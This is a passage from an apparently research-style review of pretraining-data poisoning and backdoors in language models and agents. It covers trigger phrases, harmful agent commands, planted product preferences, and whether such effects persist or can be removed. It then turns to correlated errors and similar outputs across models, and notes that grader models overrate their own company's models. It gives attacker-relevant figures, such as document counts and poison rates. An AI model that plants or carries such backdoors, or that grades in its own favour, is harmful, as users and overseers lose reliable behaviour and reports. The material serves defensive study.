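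The figure of 250 documents may be too low when the planted text is short. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied averaged about 38 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens of planted text, compared with 420,000 in the experiment. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, but if it does, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match that total. At the earlier inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, that would take about 6.5 million attempts, compared with 190,000 for 250 comments.

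### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean text may sometimes help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists for a user called Michael, under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

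Their explanation uses a simple regression. Let T be 1 if the request is for a list of numbers and M be 1 if it mentions Michael, and suppose the model learns

strength of the German habit = a × T + b × M.

In the poisoned examples, T and M are both always 1, so the data determine only the sum a + b. The model may therefore tie the German habit mostly to the task, in which case it doesn't affect ordinary conversation. The clean examples have T = 1, M = 0 and no German habit, which pushes a towards zero. b then has to rise to fit the poisoned examples, which makes the name a trigger.

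This effect depends on clean data that closely resembles the poison. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce it, and the backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Pretraining text is far more varied than lists of numbers, so it is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining. The experiments show that testing suspicious data on its own can miss a backdoor, and that diluting poisoned data with clean data isn't necessarily harmless.

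### Backdoors after post-training

Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models before any realistic post-training, so their results leave open whether such backdoors would survive in a finished assistant. That seems to depend on which behaviour was planted.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with a poison rate of 0.1 percent or lower. They then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and measured how often a trigger made the agent issue a harmful command.

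With one kind of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. With another kind, it did so for 10.5 percent. It almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Both percentages would be much lower with a single attempt per prompt. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, 92.7 percent would correspond to about 8 percent per attempt, but prompts differ, so the true average could be a good deal higher.

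The backdoor also worked more often in larger agents. The more effective trigger succeeded 13.1 percent of the time in the smallest agent, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. They can't say whether the trend continues beyond 4 billion parameters.

At lower rates, the attack was much weaker. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of tokens, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts. That is ten times the number of documents in the gibberish experiment, with a similar number of tokens. The result comes from a single training run, and individual runs varied a lot. At the 0.1 percent rate, one run reached 20 percent, while the average of three was 10.5 percent. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents is not enough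 for every backdoor in a finished product.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning greatly reduced inherited backdoors in software-engineering agents, but that later reinforcement learning could preserve what remained and sometimes strengthen it.

A plausible reason backdoors survive is that clean post-training rarely includes the trigger. A developer can improve the model's answers to thousands of normal requests without correcting its response to the one unusual string.

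### Beliefs without a trigger

If text planted in the training data teaches a model a false or slanted belief, anyone who asks about the subject may get the slanted answer. But testers can discover the slant by asking an ordinary question, and the rest of the corpus may contain many statements that contradict the planted belief.

Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, giving reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The rest of the pretraining data came from the web portion of Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

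The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the first answer a higher probability, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5, which was 19.0 points higher than a clean model's 52.5. After fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.6 points, a net change in about one comparison in forty. The difference shrank less for the smallest model, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

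Those results are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Graf and colleagues also tried text without speaker labels, which looks more like a normal web comment. It shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but after fine-tuning that model scored 0.3 points below the clean one, which is best read as no effect. In the smallest model, the same kind of text still had an effect of 9.0 points after fine-tuning.

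Natural-looking comments might still influence a large assistant. The largest model tested here is tiny by current standards, and Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose usually outlasted poison laid out as conversations. They planted a triggered action rather than a preference, so both results may be correct. We can't infer from either one how format affects planted text in general.

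Graf and colleagues' measurements may also overstate the drop. They tested each base model in the same format as its poison but the fine-tuned models in a chat format that the poison didn't use, so some of the preference may have remained without showing up in the new format. Another difficulty is that 40 texts have to be repeated very often to make up 0.1 percent of a corpus. At about 50 tokens per text, the largest model would have seen each one roughly 26,000 times. A filter like Meta's, which removes frequently repeated lines, would delete most of the copies.

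Zhang and colleagues got a more worrying result with larger models, of up to 7 billion parameters. Their planted preferences still had a measurable effect after both stages of post-training. They spread the poison over 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, whereas Graf and colleagues used all of theirs on one pair of companies at a time. The two studies differ too much in data and post-training to say why one found more persistence than the other.

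Labelling a falsehood as false may not stop a model from learning it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on synthetic documents changed models' beliefs even when the documents carried a clear warning that they were false. The warnings weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. The experiment did not use web pages in a pretraining corpus, but the result suggests that a warning may not affect a model as it would a human reader.

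### Whether amount or share matters for beliefs

For a large corpus, it matters greatly whether the effect of planted text depends on the number of insertions or on their share of the corpus. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.001 percent means 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 insertions of 50 tokens each. If planted beliefs depend on the share, a corpus ten times as large would require two million insertions for the same effect. If they depend on the number, as simple backdoors seem to, 200,000 insertions would have the same effect in the larger corpus.

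No one has settled which is right, but the scores for base models provide some weak evidence. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, so some pairs of models were trained on about the same amount of poison at rates that differed tenfold. The table compares these pairs, using 40 training tokens per parameter to calculate the amounts.

| Planted tokens | Smaller base model | Larger base model |
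|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65M parameters at 0.01 percent: +9.5 points | 709M at 0.001 percent: +11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150M at 0.01 percent: +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001 percent: +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1 percent: +18.6 | 709M at 0.01 percent: +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150M at 0.1 percent: +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01 percent: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the effects on the two models are within two points of each other, even though the larger model saw about nine to eleven times as much text. But at a constant poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, the effect rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. So the amount of poison seems to predict the effect on a base model better than its share of the training data does.

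This is weak evidence, though. The effect levels off near 20 points, so the last two rows would look similar under many explanations. Model size also changes along with the amount of text, and larger models may learn more from each insertion. After fine-tuning, the pattern disappears, and the larger model in every pair shows an effect two to five points smaller. That could be because the poison made up a smaller share of its training text, or because fine-tuning works better on larger models.

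A third possibility is that what matters is the share of text about the subject:

planted statements / (planted statements + genuine statements about the same subject).

If the web contains 20 million genuine statements comparing two aircraft makers, 200,000 planted ones make up about 1 percent of the total. If it contains only 2,000 genuine statements about an obscure claim, the same number of planted ones makes up 99 percent. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses a similar ratio to study how further training changes a model's beliefs. Its training text consists only of statements about the facts it tests, and between 10 and 100 percent of them are false. Those proportions would be implausible for an entire web corpus, but plausible for a subject that few people write about.

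A mathematical theory of poisoning might seem likely to resolve this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's general ability to predict clean text gets worse as the poison rate ε increases. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity followed an approximate power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate around a well-behaved optimum, a should generally be 2. Cutting the rate tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so they built a simplified model in which rare examples carry a lot of information and found two possible exponents:

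a = q/(q + 2), or a = 2 − 2/q.

Here q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The first exponent applies when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and the second when there is far more data than parameters. With q = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage about 5-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

In the first case, a fixed amount of poison in a corpus 20 times as large would do about one seventh of the damage, since 20 to the power 2/3 is about 7.4. In this theory, dilution therefore protects a model's general quality. That doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because a model can learn a narrow response to one trigger with almost no change in its average performance. But Halder and colleagues didn't measure planted beliefs or the success of backdoors, and they used higher poison rates than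 studies of targeted attacks. So a preference for Boeing could behave like general damage, like a backdoor, or like neither.

### Whether repair requires full retraining

Poison can sometimes be removed without training a new model, though Graf and colleagues reasonably warn that mitigation "may require retraining models from scratch". If retraining were the only remedy and a campaign affected several developers, each of them would have to repeat pretraining.

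Their own experiment is a counterexample, since a modest round of fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference from the largest model. Backdoors are harder to remove, but they can fade too. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger slowly became less effective. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been arranged during training, but they couldn't explain the pattern from only three cases. They think enough clean training may remove some backdoors.

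A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally when it appears. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether removing known triggers this way also helps with unknown ones. Its test models include Gaperon, whose developers planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. A control model gets further training without any trigger examples, so that the researchers can distinguish deliberate removal from ordinary forgetting.

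The more serious difficulty is knowing whether a repair has worked. A developer can check whether fine-tuning removed a preference about Boeing by asking the model about the company before and after. But if the problem is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, ordinary tests will look normal both times. The developer may then retrain the model because there is no other way to be confident that the backdoor is gone.

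Retraining only helps if the developer first finds and removes the poisoned documents, or the new model will learn from them again. A developer who can find them may be able to resume from a saved copy of the model instead of starting over. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, a copy saved 40 percent of the way through has been trained on only about 100 of them, which was too few to create the gibberish backdoor. Resuming from that copy with cleaned data might prevent the backdoor without repeating the first 40 percent of training. No one seems to have tested this, and it would be less useful for behaviours that a model learns from fewer examples.

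### Frontier models and several developers

The largest of these models pretrained from scratch on poisoned text has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. *Common Corpus* puts the training data of recent open-weight models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as many. No public result shows whether 250 documents, or any other number, would plant a backdoor in a model of that scale. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own because attack success rose with model size, but a trend across three small models is weak evidence about much larger ones. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted were less persistent in larger models, so the effect of model size may depend on the behaviour planted.

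These experiments also leave out a stage that many frontier developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which they give more weight to high-quality text. This stage could remove the effect of poison from low-quality pages, or strengthen it if some of the planted text passed as high quality. Frontier models also go through far more extensive post-training than the models in most of the experiments.

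No published study seems to have put one campaign of planted text through several developers' complete pipelines. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survives Dolma 3's filters, but in their training experiment they added the poison at rates they chose. The other researchers inserted their poison directly into the training data. To test the whole chain, someone would have to add the same documents to a copy of a raw crawl, filter it separately with the FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 pipelines, train a model on each result and give each model different post-training.

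So far, the case that one campaign could affect several models depends on combining results from different studies. Planted backdoors have worked in several kinds of model and on several corpora, so they don't seem to depend on one developer's design. If post-training usually but not always removes planted behaviour, the same campaign could affect one company's assistant but not another's, even when both base models learned the behaviour.

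## Whether models err together, and whether shared data is the cause

If shared web text makes models fail together, their everyday mistakes should overlap to some degree. Language models from different developers do make many of the same mistakes. Showing that shared data is the cause is much harder, because capable models would agree on some wrong answers even if they had learned from unrelated text.

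### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest study of shared mistakes, by Kim and colleagues, uses answers from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 open models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models, many of them proprietary, answered 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study measured error agreement, which excludes the agreement on right answers that any two accurate models would show.

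A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that each pick a wrong option at random agree with probability 1/(k − 1). The 60 percent agreement mentioned earlier comes from HELM, whose questions have four options, so agreement by chance would be about 33 percent. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, two models gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time when both erred, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

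A few pairs of models were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22 percent of HELM's questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Training on similar web pages seems unlikely to explain such a close match, so the models may be connected in a way that neither company has disclosed.

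Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs agree most. For HELM, the result was

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022C + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂,

where C is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise, and a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average. Two average models from different companies would have an agreement of about 0.60. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it would be about 0.74. Accuracy therefore matters much more than having the same developer, which adds only 0.02. On Hugging Face, the same increase in both accuracies adds 0.05, a shared developer adds 0.07 and a shared architecture 0.08.

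The regression doesn't include training data, because developers rarely disclose it. But a company probably reuses much of its data from one model to the next, so if data mattered a lot, its models should share far more mistakes with each other than with a rival's models. Yet sharing a developer had only a small effect. Either data matters less than people think, or rivals' data is so similar that changing company makes little difference. Almost every study of this question has the same ambiguity.

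Shared mistakes already affect how developers test models. When one model grades another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that every model they used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models, from five companies, rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate a job market.

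In one version, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each ranked the applicants at random, the share whom all of them rejected would be

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Not all of these rejections are mistakes. Some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and 20 competent human recruiters would have turned many of them down too. Using several models did help, since far more applicants got no interviews when every firm used the same one. It helped slightly less if all the models came from one company, or if each firm used some company's latest model.

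In another version, each firm fills one post and each applicant can take only one job. When all the firms used one model, they did worst at hiring the people whom human raters preferred. They did best with the latest models from the five companies. Those models agree with each other more than randomly chosen ones do, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The applicants who found jobs were happiest with their employers when all the firms used the same model, because a few people received many offers and could choose among them. This is one reason evidence of correlated errors doesn't settle how much harm monoculture does.

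### Correlated forecasting errors

Forecasting is a useful test because an event eventually shows who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had been resolved between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on a question is

e = p − o,

where p is its forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini 0.74. Spiro concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise".

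The models may have read about some of the outcomes, because many questions closed before the models' training data ended. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95 percent confident, which applied to 27.1 percent of the questions. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set, so leaks of this kind don't explain the result.

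A more serious difficulty is that both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that half of all events happen, and that two forecasters know nothing about any of them. Their forecasts vary independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

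0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80.

These two forecasters share only ignorance, but their errors are as closely correlated as those of the three models. The example is fairly close to how the models performed. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.25. On the questions without suspected leaks, Gemini scored 0.248, GPT-4o 0.242 and Claude 0.212, while the Metaculus community scored 0.100.

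Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for these correlations. Spiro compares them with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from the same calculation on similar questions. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is constant within each group, so any remaining correlation must come from the forecasts.

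The raw figure is still useful for averaging the three models. If their errors have similar variances, an average correlation of 0.77 means averaging reduces the error variance by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated. But the figure doesn't show that the models learned the same wrong things.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the shared outcomes can't explain that. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons for the correlated errors, but doesn't test any of them.

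Spiro also compared the models' biases with people's. Across five subjects, such as technology and geopolitics, the models' average bias correlated at 0.87 with that of Metaculus users on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. If so, a developer could not avoid the problem by switching to a different crawl, because people with the same biases wrote the pages in both. But a correlation across five subjects is very weak evidence, and the correlation was −0.28 on the 60 questions from after ChatGPT's release.

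### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot don't have one right answer, so researchers have also looked at whether different models give similar answers to open-ended ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 open and closed models on 100 requests, which they took from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 50 answers per model to each request. To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is

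u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, and GPT-4o, a closed model from the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river, and a smaller number to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or synthetic data could explain the similarity, but say the causes are unclear because developers don't publish enough about their training.

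In a September 2026 reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues questioned how surprising these scores are. Jiang and colleagues had given one reference point, the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will be on the same topic and share some words. They therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of strong convergence.

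This explains much of the effect but not all of it. In one test in the original study, 61.2 percent of answer pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. That test compared answers from the same model, so it shows how often a model repeats itself rather than how closely different models agree. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, to 0.82, which is well above it.

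Jiang and colleagues also measured agreement between models by pooling 1,250 answers from 25 models to the same request, finding the 50 most similar, and counting how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had its own style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. It is hard to say whether 8 is high without knowing the count for answers written by 25 people.

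Schaeffer and colleagues also looked again at the metaphors about time. Among 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2 percent compared time to a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. The answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the original description of two groups suggests. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating what people usually write. The researchers tried to test this by collecting human answers to three requests, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

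*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models in five families with answers written by human volunteers. It used 390 requests in 13 languages from an existing dataset, which usually had about three human answers per request. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than the people's. The other eight pairs all included a very small model whose answers in some languages had become incoherent.

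All three studies used the same embedding model, so their figures appear together in the table. The requests and the models tested differ, so small differences between studies mean little.

| Answers compared | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, model answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
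| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, one model asked repeatedly | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

Two people's answers to the same request score as less similar than two model answers that express different ideas. This suggests that some of the similarity between models comes from a common way of writing rather than from common ideas. Length may also contribute, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, and longer answers may cover more of the same points. When Davey and colleagues shortened every answer to 500 characters, the result hardly changed, but they report this check only for answers from the same model. They also tested none of the leading closed models.

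Still, the human baseline makes it fairly likely that different models answer open-ended requests more alike than people do. This is a weaker kind of common failure than giving the same wrong answer. It does little harm when models describe a phone case, but similar accounts of a disputed election could leave people with only one version of events. None of the three studies measured whether the shared content was false.

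### What happens when models share training examples

Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data directly by training their own small models on records about people rather than text. With US census data, for example, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict the person's income relative to the poverty line, and a third to predict whether the person had health insurance. They then calculated H, their ratio of actual to expected joint failures, for the three models.

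In the shared condition, all three models were trained on data from the same n people. In the separate condition, each had its own n people from the same dataset. The models were about equally accurate in both conditions, but H was generally higher in the shared one. Bommasani and colleagues found this across three datasets and four kinds of model, although in some cases the separate models' failures coincided just as much or more.

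The difference shrank as n grew, for a simple reason. Suppose that 10 percent of the population belongs to some group. In a random sample of n people, the group's share has a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n),

which is 3 percentage points for 100 people and 0.03 points for a million. Small samples have different quirks, so models trained on them make different mistakes. Large samples all resemble the population, so it hardly matters whether two models use the same one.

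Two developers who crawl the web separately are much like the models with separate samples, because both corpora are enormous samples of the same web. If the comparison holds, separate crawls would do little to prevent mistakes that come from the web's general composition. Both conditions in the experiment used the same data source, so the results don't show what happens when data comes from a different one. The experiment also involved no planted records, so it provides little evidence about poisoning.

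Bommasani and colleagues expected that building on the same foundation model (a large pretrained model that others adapt) would also make failures coincide. To test this on images, they trained models to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, an OpenAI foundation model, while others learned only from the celebrity photographs. Contrary to the prediction, failures coincided most among the models that did not use CLIP.

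The suggested explanation is that a model trained only on celebrity photographs picks up the peculiarities of that collection, while CLIP is less likely to pick up such peculiarities because its training set is much larger. A large shared source could therefore cause fewer common failures than a small one, so more sharing may not always mean more failures.

The results for text fitted the prediction better. Bommasani and colleagues adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting film reviews and detecting hate speech. Failures coincided most when they left all of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. When they changed fewer than 0.1 percent of the parameters, failures coincided about as much as when all of them could change. The proportion of parameters that two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.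 This suggests that companies adapting the same open-weight model could make their models' failures less alike with even small changes, though the tasks tested were much simpler than answering users' questions.

### Other reasons for models to agree

Rising accuracy is probably the most important rival explanation. A weak model that doesn't understand a question may choose any of the wrong answers, but a stronger one rules out the silly options and chooses a wrong answer only if it is plausible. Suppose that on four-option questions the most tempting wrong answer attracts 75 percent of all errors and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. Two models that err independently will then give the same wrong answer with probability

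0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59,

almost exactly the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Agreement well above a third is therefore possible without any connection between the models, as long as they find the same answers tempting.

This doesn't rule out shared data, because the web may make a wrong answer tempting. If thousands of pages repeat a misconception about history, models trained on those pages will prefer it to the other options. But some wrong answers are tempting for other reasons, such as an easily forgotten step in a sum. Such questions would mislead even people who had never read the same pages.

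Faulty questions could make models seem to agree more as they improve. Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 2 percent of four-option questions, and that two models both give the correct answer to all of them. The test counts this as a shared error every time. Suppose also that the models choose at random when they are truly wrong, and so agree a third of the time. For two weak models that are both truly wrong on another 30 percent of questions, the measured agreement is

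(2 + 30/3) / 32 ≈ 0.38.

For two strong models that are both truly wrong on only 4 percent, it is

(2 + 4/3) / 6 ≈ 0.56.

Faulty questions make up a larger share of the strong models' remaining errors, even though these models are no more alike in their true errors. Ambiguous questions would have a similar effect if strong models tended to read them the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for harder questions or for wrong answers that are nearly right. Jo and colleagues did adjust for difficulty but could not tell whether difficulty or real similarity between models explained the agreement.

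Similar post-training is a better explanation for the open-ended answers. Most developers train their assistants to give answers that human raters like, which may lead the assistants to use the same safe metaphor or advertising style. Jiang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that linked such training to less varied output. Davey and colleagues found that OLMo 2 and Mistral models repeated themselves less than the others, and speculate that these models had lighter post-training. Almost all of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from DCLM-Baseline, which is drawn from Common Crawl, so if Davey and colleagues are right, training on Common Crawl doesn't by itself make a model's answers uniform.

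The effect of prompts also suggests that models can produce ideas that they rarely give in response to a plain request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, however, so the prompt may have changed how often each idea appeared without adding new ones.

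Distillation is another possible cause. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that groups of models trained on one model's outputs shared more weaknesses than the models they had started from. Distillation could give closed and open models in particular the same weaknesses, because developers of open models often train them on answers from leading closed ones. But the model that produced the outputs may have learned the shared mistake from the web.

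### Different data recipes from one web

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pretraining data on language models. It compared which unsafe prompts 150 small models failed to refuse. These failures correlated at 0.811 across training runs on the same data recipe and at 0.779 across different recipes.

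The obvious reading is that data matters little. Changing the recipe lowered the correlation by only 0.032, so models trained on different data failed on nearly the same prompts as models trained on the same data. In a simple model, we can divide the variation in failures from one prompt to another into three parts:

- 0.779 that all the models have in common
- 0.811 − 0.779 = 0.032 that depends on the data recipe
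- 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 that differs from one training run to the next.

If this reading is right, a developer who wants a model with different weaknesses would gain more by training again on the same data than by choosing another training recipe.

But the 0.779 includes the effect of anything all the recipes share, such as how hard each prompt is to refuse and the safety training, which was the same for every model. If the recipes all draw on one web, it also includes the influence of that web. An experiment can't measure the effect of something it never varies. A comparison of people's health in 25 towns that all took water from one river might show little difference between the towns, but that wouldn't mean the water was harmless.

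The more of the 25 recipes that derive from Common Crawl, the stronger this objection is, because the experiment then provides less evidence about independent data. The main recipe, DCLM-Baseline, does derive from it. Even a recipe that added books or scientific papers to its web text would still share the web's influence with the others.

Both readings imply that filtering the same web in another way changes little about which prompts a model fails on. It may change how often the model fails, since the recipe accounted for 49 percent of the differences between models in overall failure rate, though with an uncertainty range of 12 to 70 percent. Better data could therefore make every model safer while leaving their remaining weaknesses just as similar.

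The result for refusals may not apply to facts, because a model learns what to refuse in safety training but learns most of its facts in pretraining. Recipes could have more effect on which historical claims a model gets wrong than on which unsafe requests it answers.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Testing whether the web is the common cause would require comparing models that learned from the web with models that didn't. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made a related comparison using two English corpora, OpenWebText and the Pile. They measured the probability that more than 1,400 copies of models, saved at different points in training, assigned to words in ordinary sentences.

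Models trained on either corpus developed in the same way. Their predictions at first mostly followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, and later of longer sequences. Three simple quantities explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the rest of the sentence. Any large body of English would probably teach a model similar things about these quantities, so some of what models have in common may come from the language rather than from a particular archive.

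This doesn't settle whether models make the same mistakes, because both corpora contain web pages and the study measured word prediction rather than false answers. Michaelov and colleagues report that models with different architectures gave very similar probabilities, with correlations of at least 0.93 after the first 80 training steps, but those models were all trained on the same text in the same order.

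To test more decisively whether shared data causes shared errors, researchers could train several sets of models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, varying only the source of the text. They would then compare how often pairs of models make the same errors as the overlap in their training text decreases.

| Pair of models | What their training data has in common | What lower agreement than in the row above would suggest |
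|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, different random seeds | Every document | (starting point) |
| Two separate samples of Common Crawl | The archive, but no documents | Particular documents cause shared errors |
| Common Crawl and a separate crawl | The web, but not the archive | Common Crawl's choice of pages matters |
| Web text and text that was never on the web | The language and much general knowledge | The web as a whole is a common cause |

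If agreement stayed about the same until the last row and then dropped sharply, shared web data would be a major cause of shared errors, and filtering it differently would do little to prevent them. If agreement stayed the same in every row, the cause would have to be something else, such as the questions, the architecture or what any large collection of human writing has in common. A drop in the second row would be better news for developers, because they could get more independent models by avoiding each other's corpora.

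The comparison would be fair only if the models were about equally accurate, since accuracy itself raises agreement, and that would be hard to arrange. A model trained on books and scientific papers will be less accurate about recent products or celebrities than one trained on the web, and may make different mistakes just because its training text covers different subjects. The researchers could limit the test to subjects that both kinds of text cover well and write new questions, which several people would check for ambiguity. They would also need to compare the models before and after giving them all the same post-training, to see how much agreement it adds.

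Finding enough text from outside the web would be another obstacle for large models, but probably not for small ones. Zhang and colleagues trained the models in their poisoning experiments on 100 billion tokens, and the pool of academic PDFs for Dolma 3 alone contains several times that much. Making sure that the text is separate from the web would be harder. Websites quote books and repost scientific papers, and recent books draw partly on online research, so a false claim may appear in both collections. Older books would avoid this but would add outdated beliefs.

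As a check, the researchers could also add the same few hundred invented facts to two of the corpora and not the others. They would then know which errors came from shared documents. They could see whether their measure of agreement detects the common source, and how many documents it takes before two otherwise separate models give the same false answer.

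## What open or closed release changes about exposure and repair

Suppose the same few hundred planted documents are in the training data of a closed model, an open-weight model and an open-data model. All three may have learned the same thing from them. How developers release the models can't undo that, but it affects who is likely to find the problem, who can fix it and how many people keep using the faulty version.

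| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can learn | How the model answers; little about its sources or filters | How the weights behave under any test; usually little about the filters | The sources, the filters and whether a given text got in |
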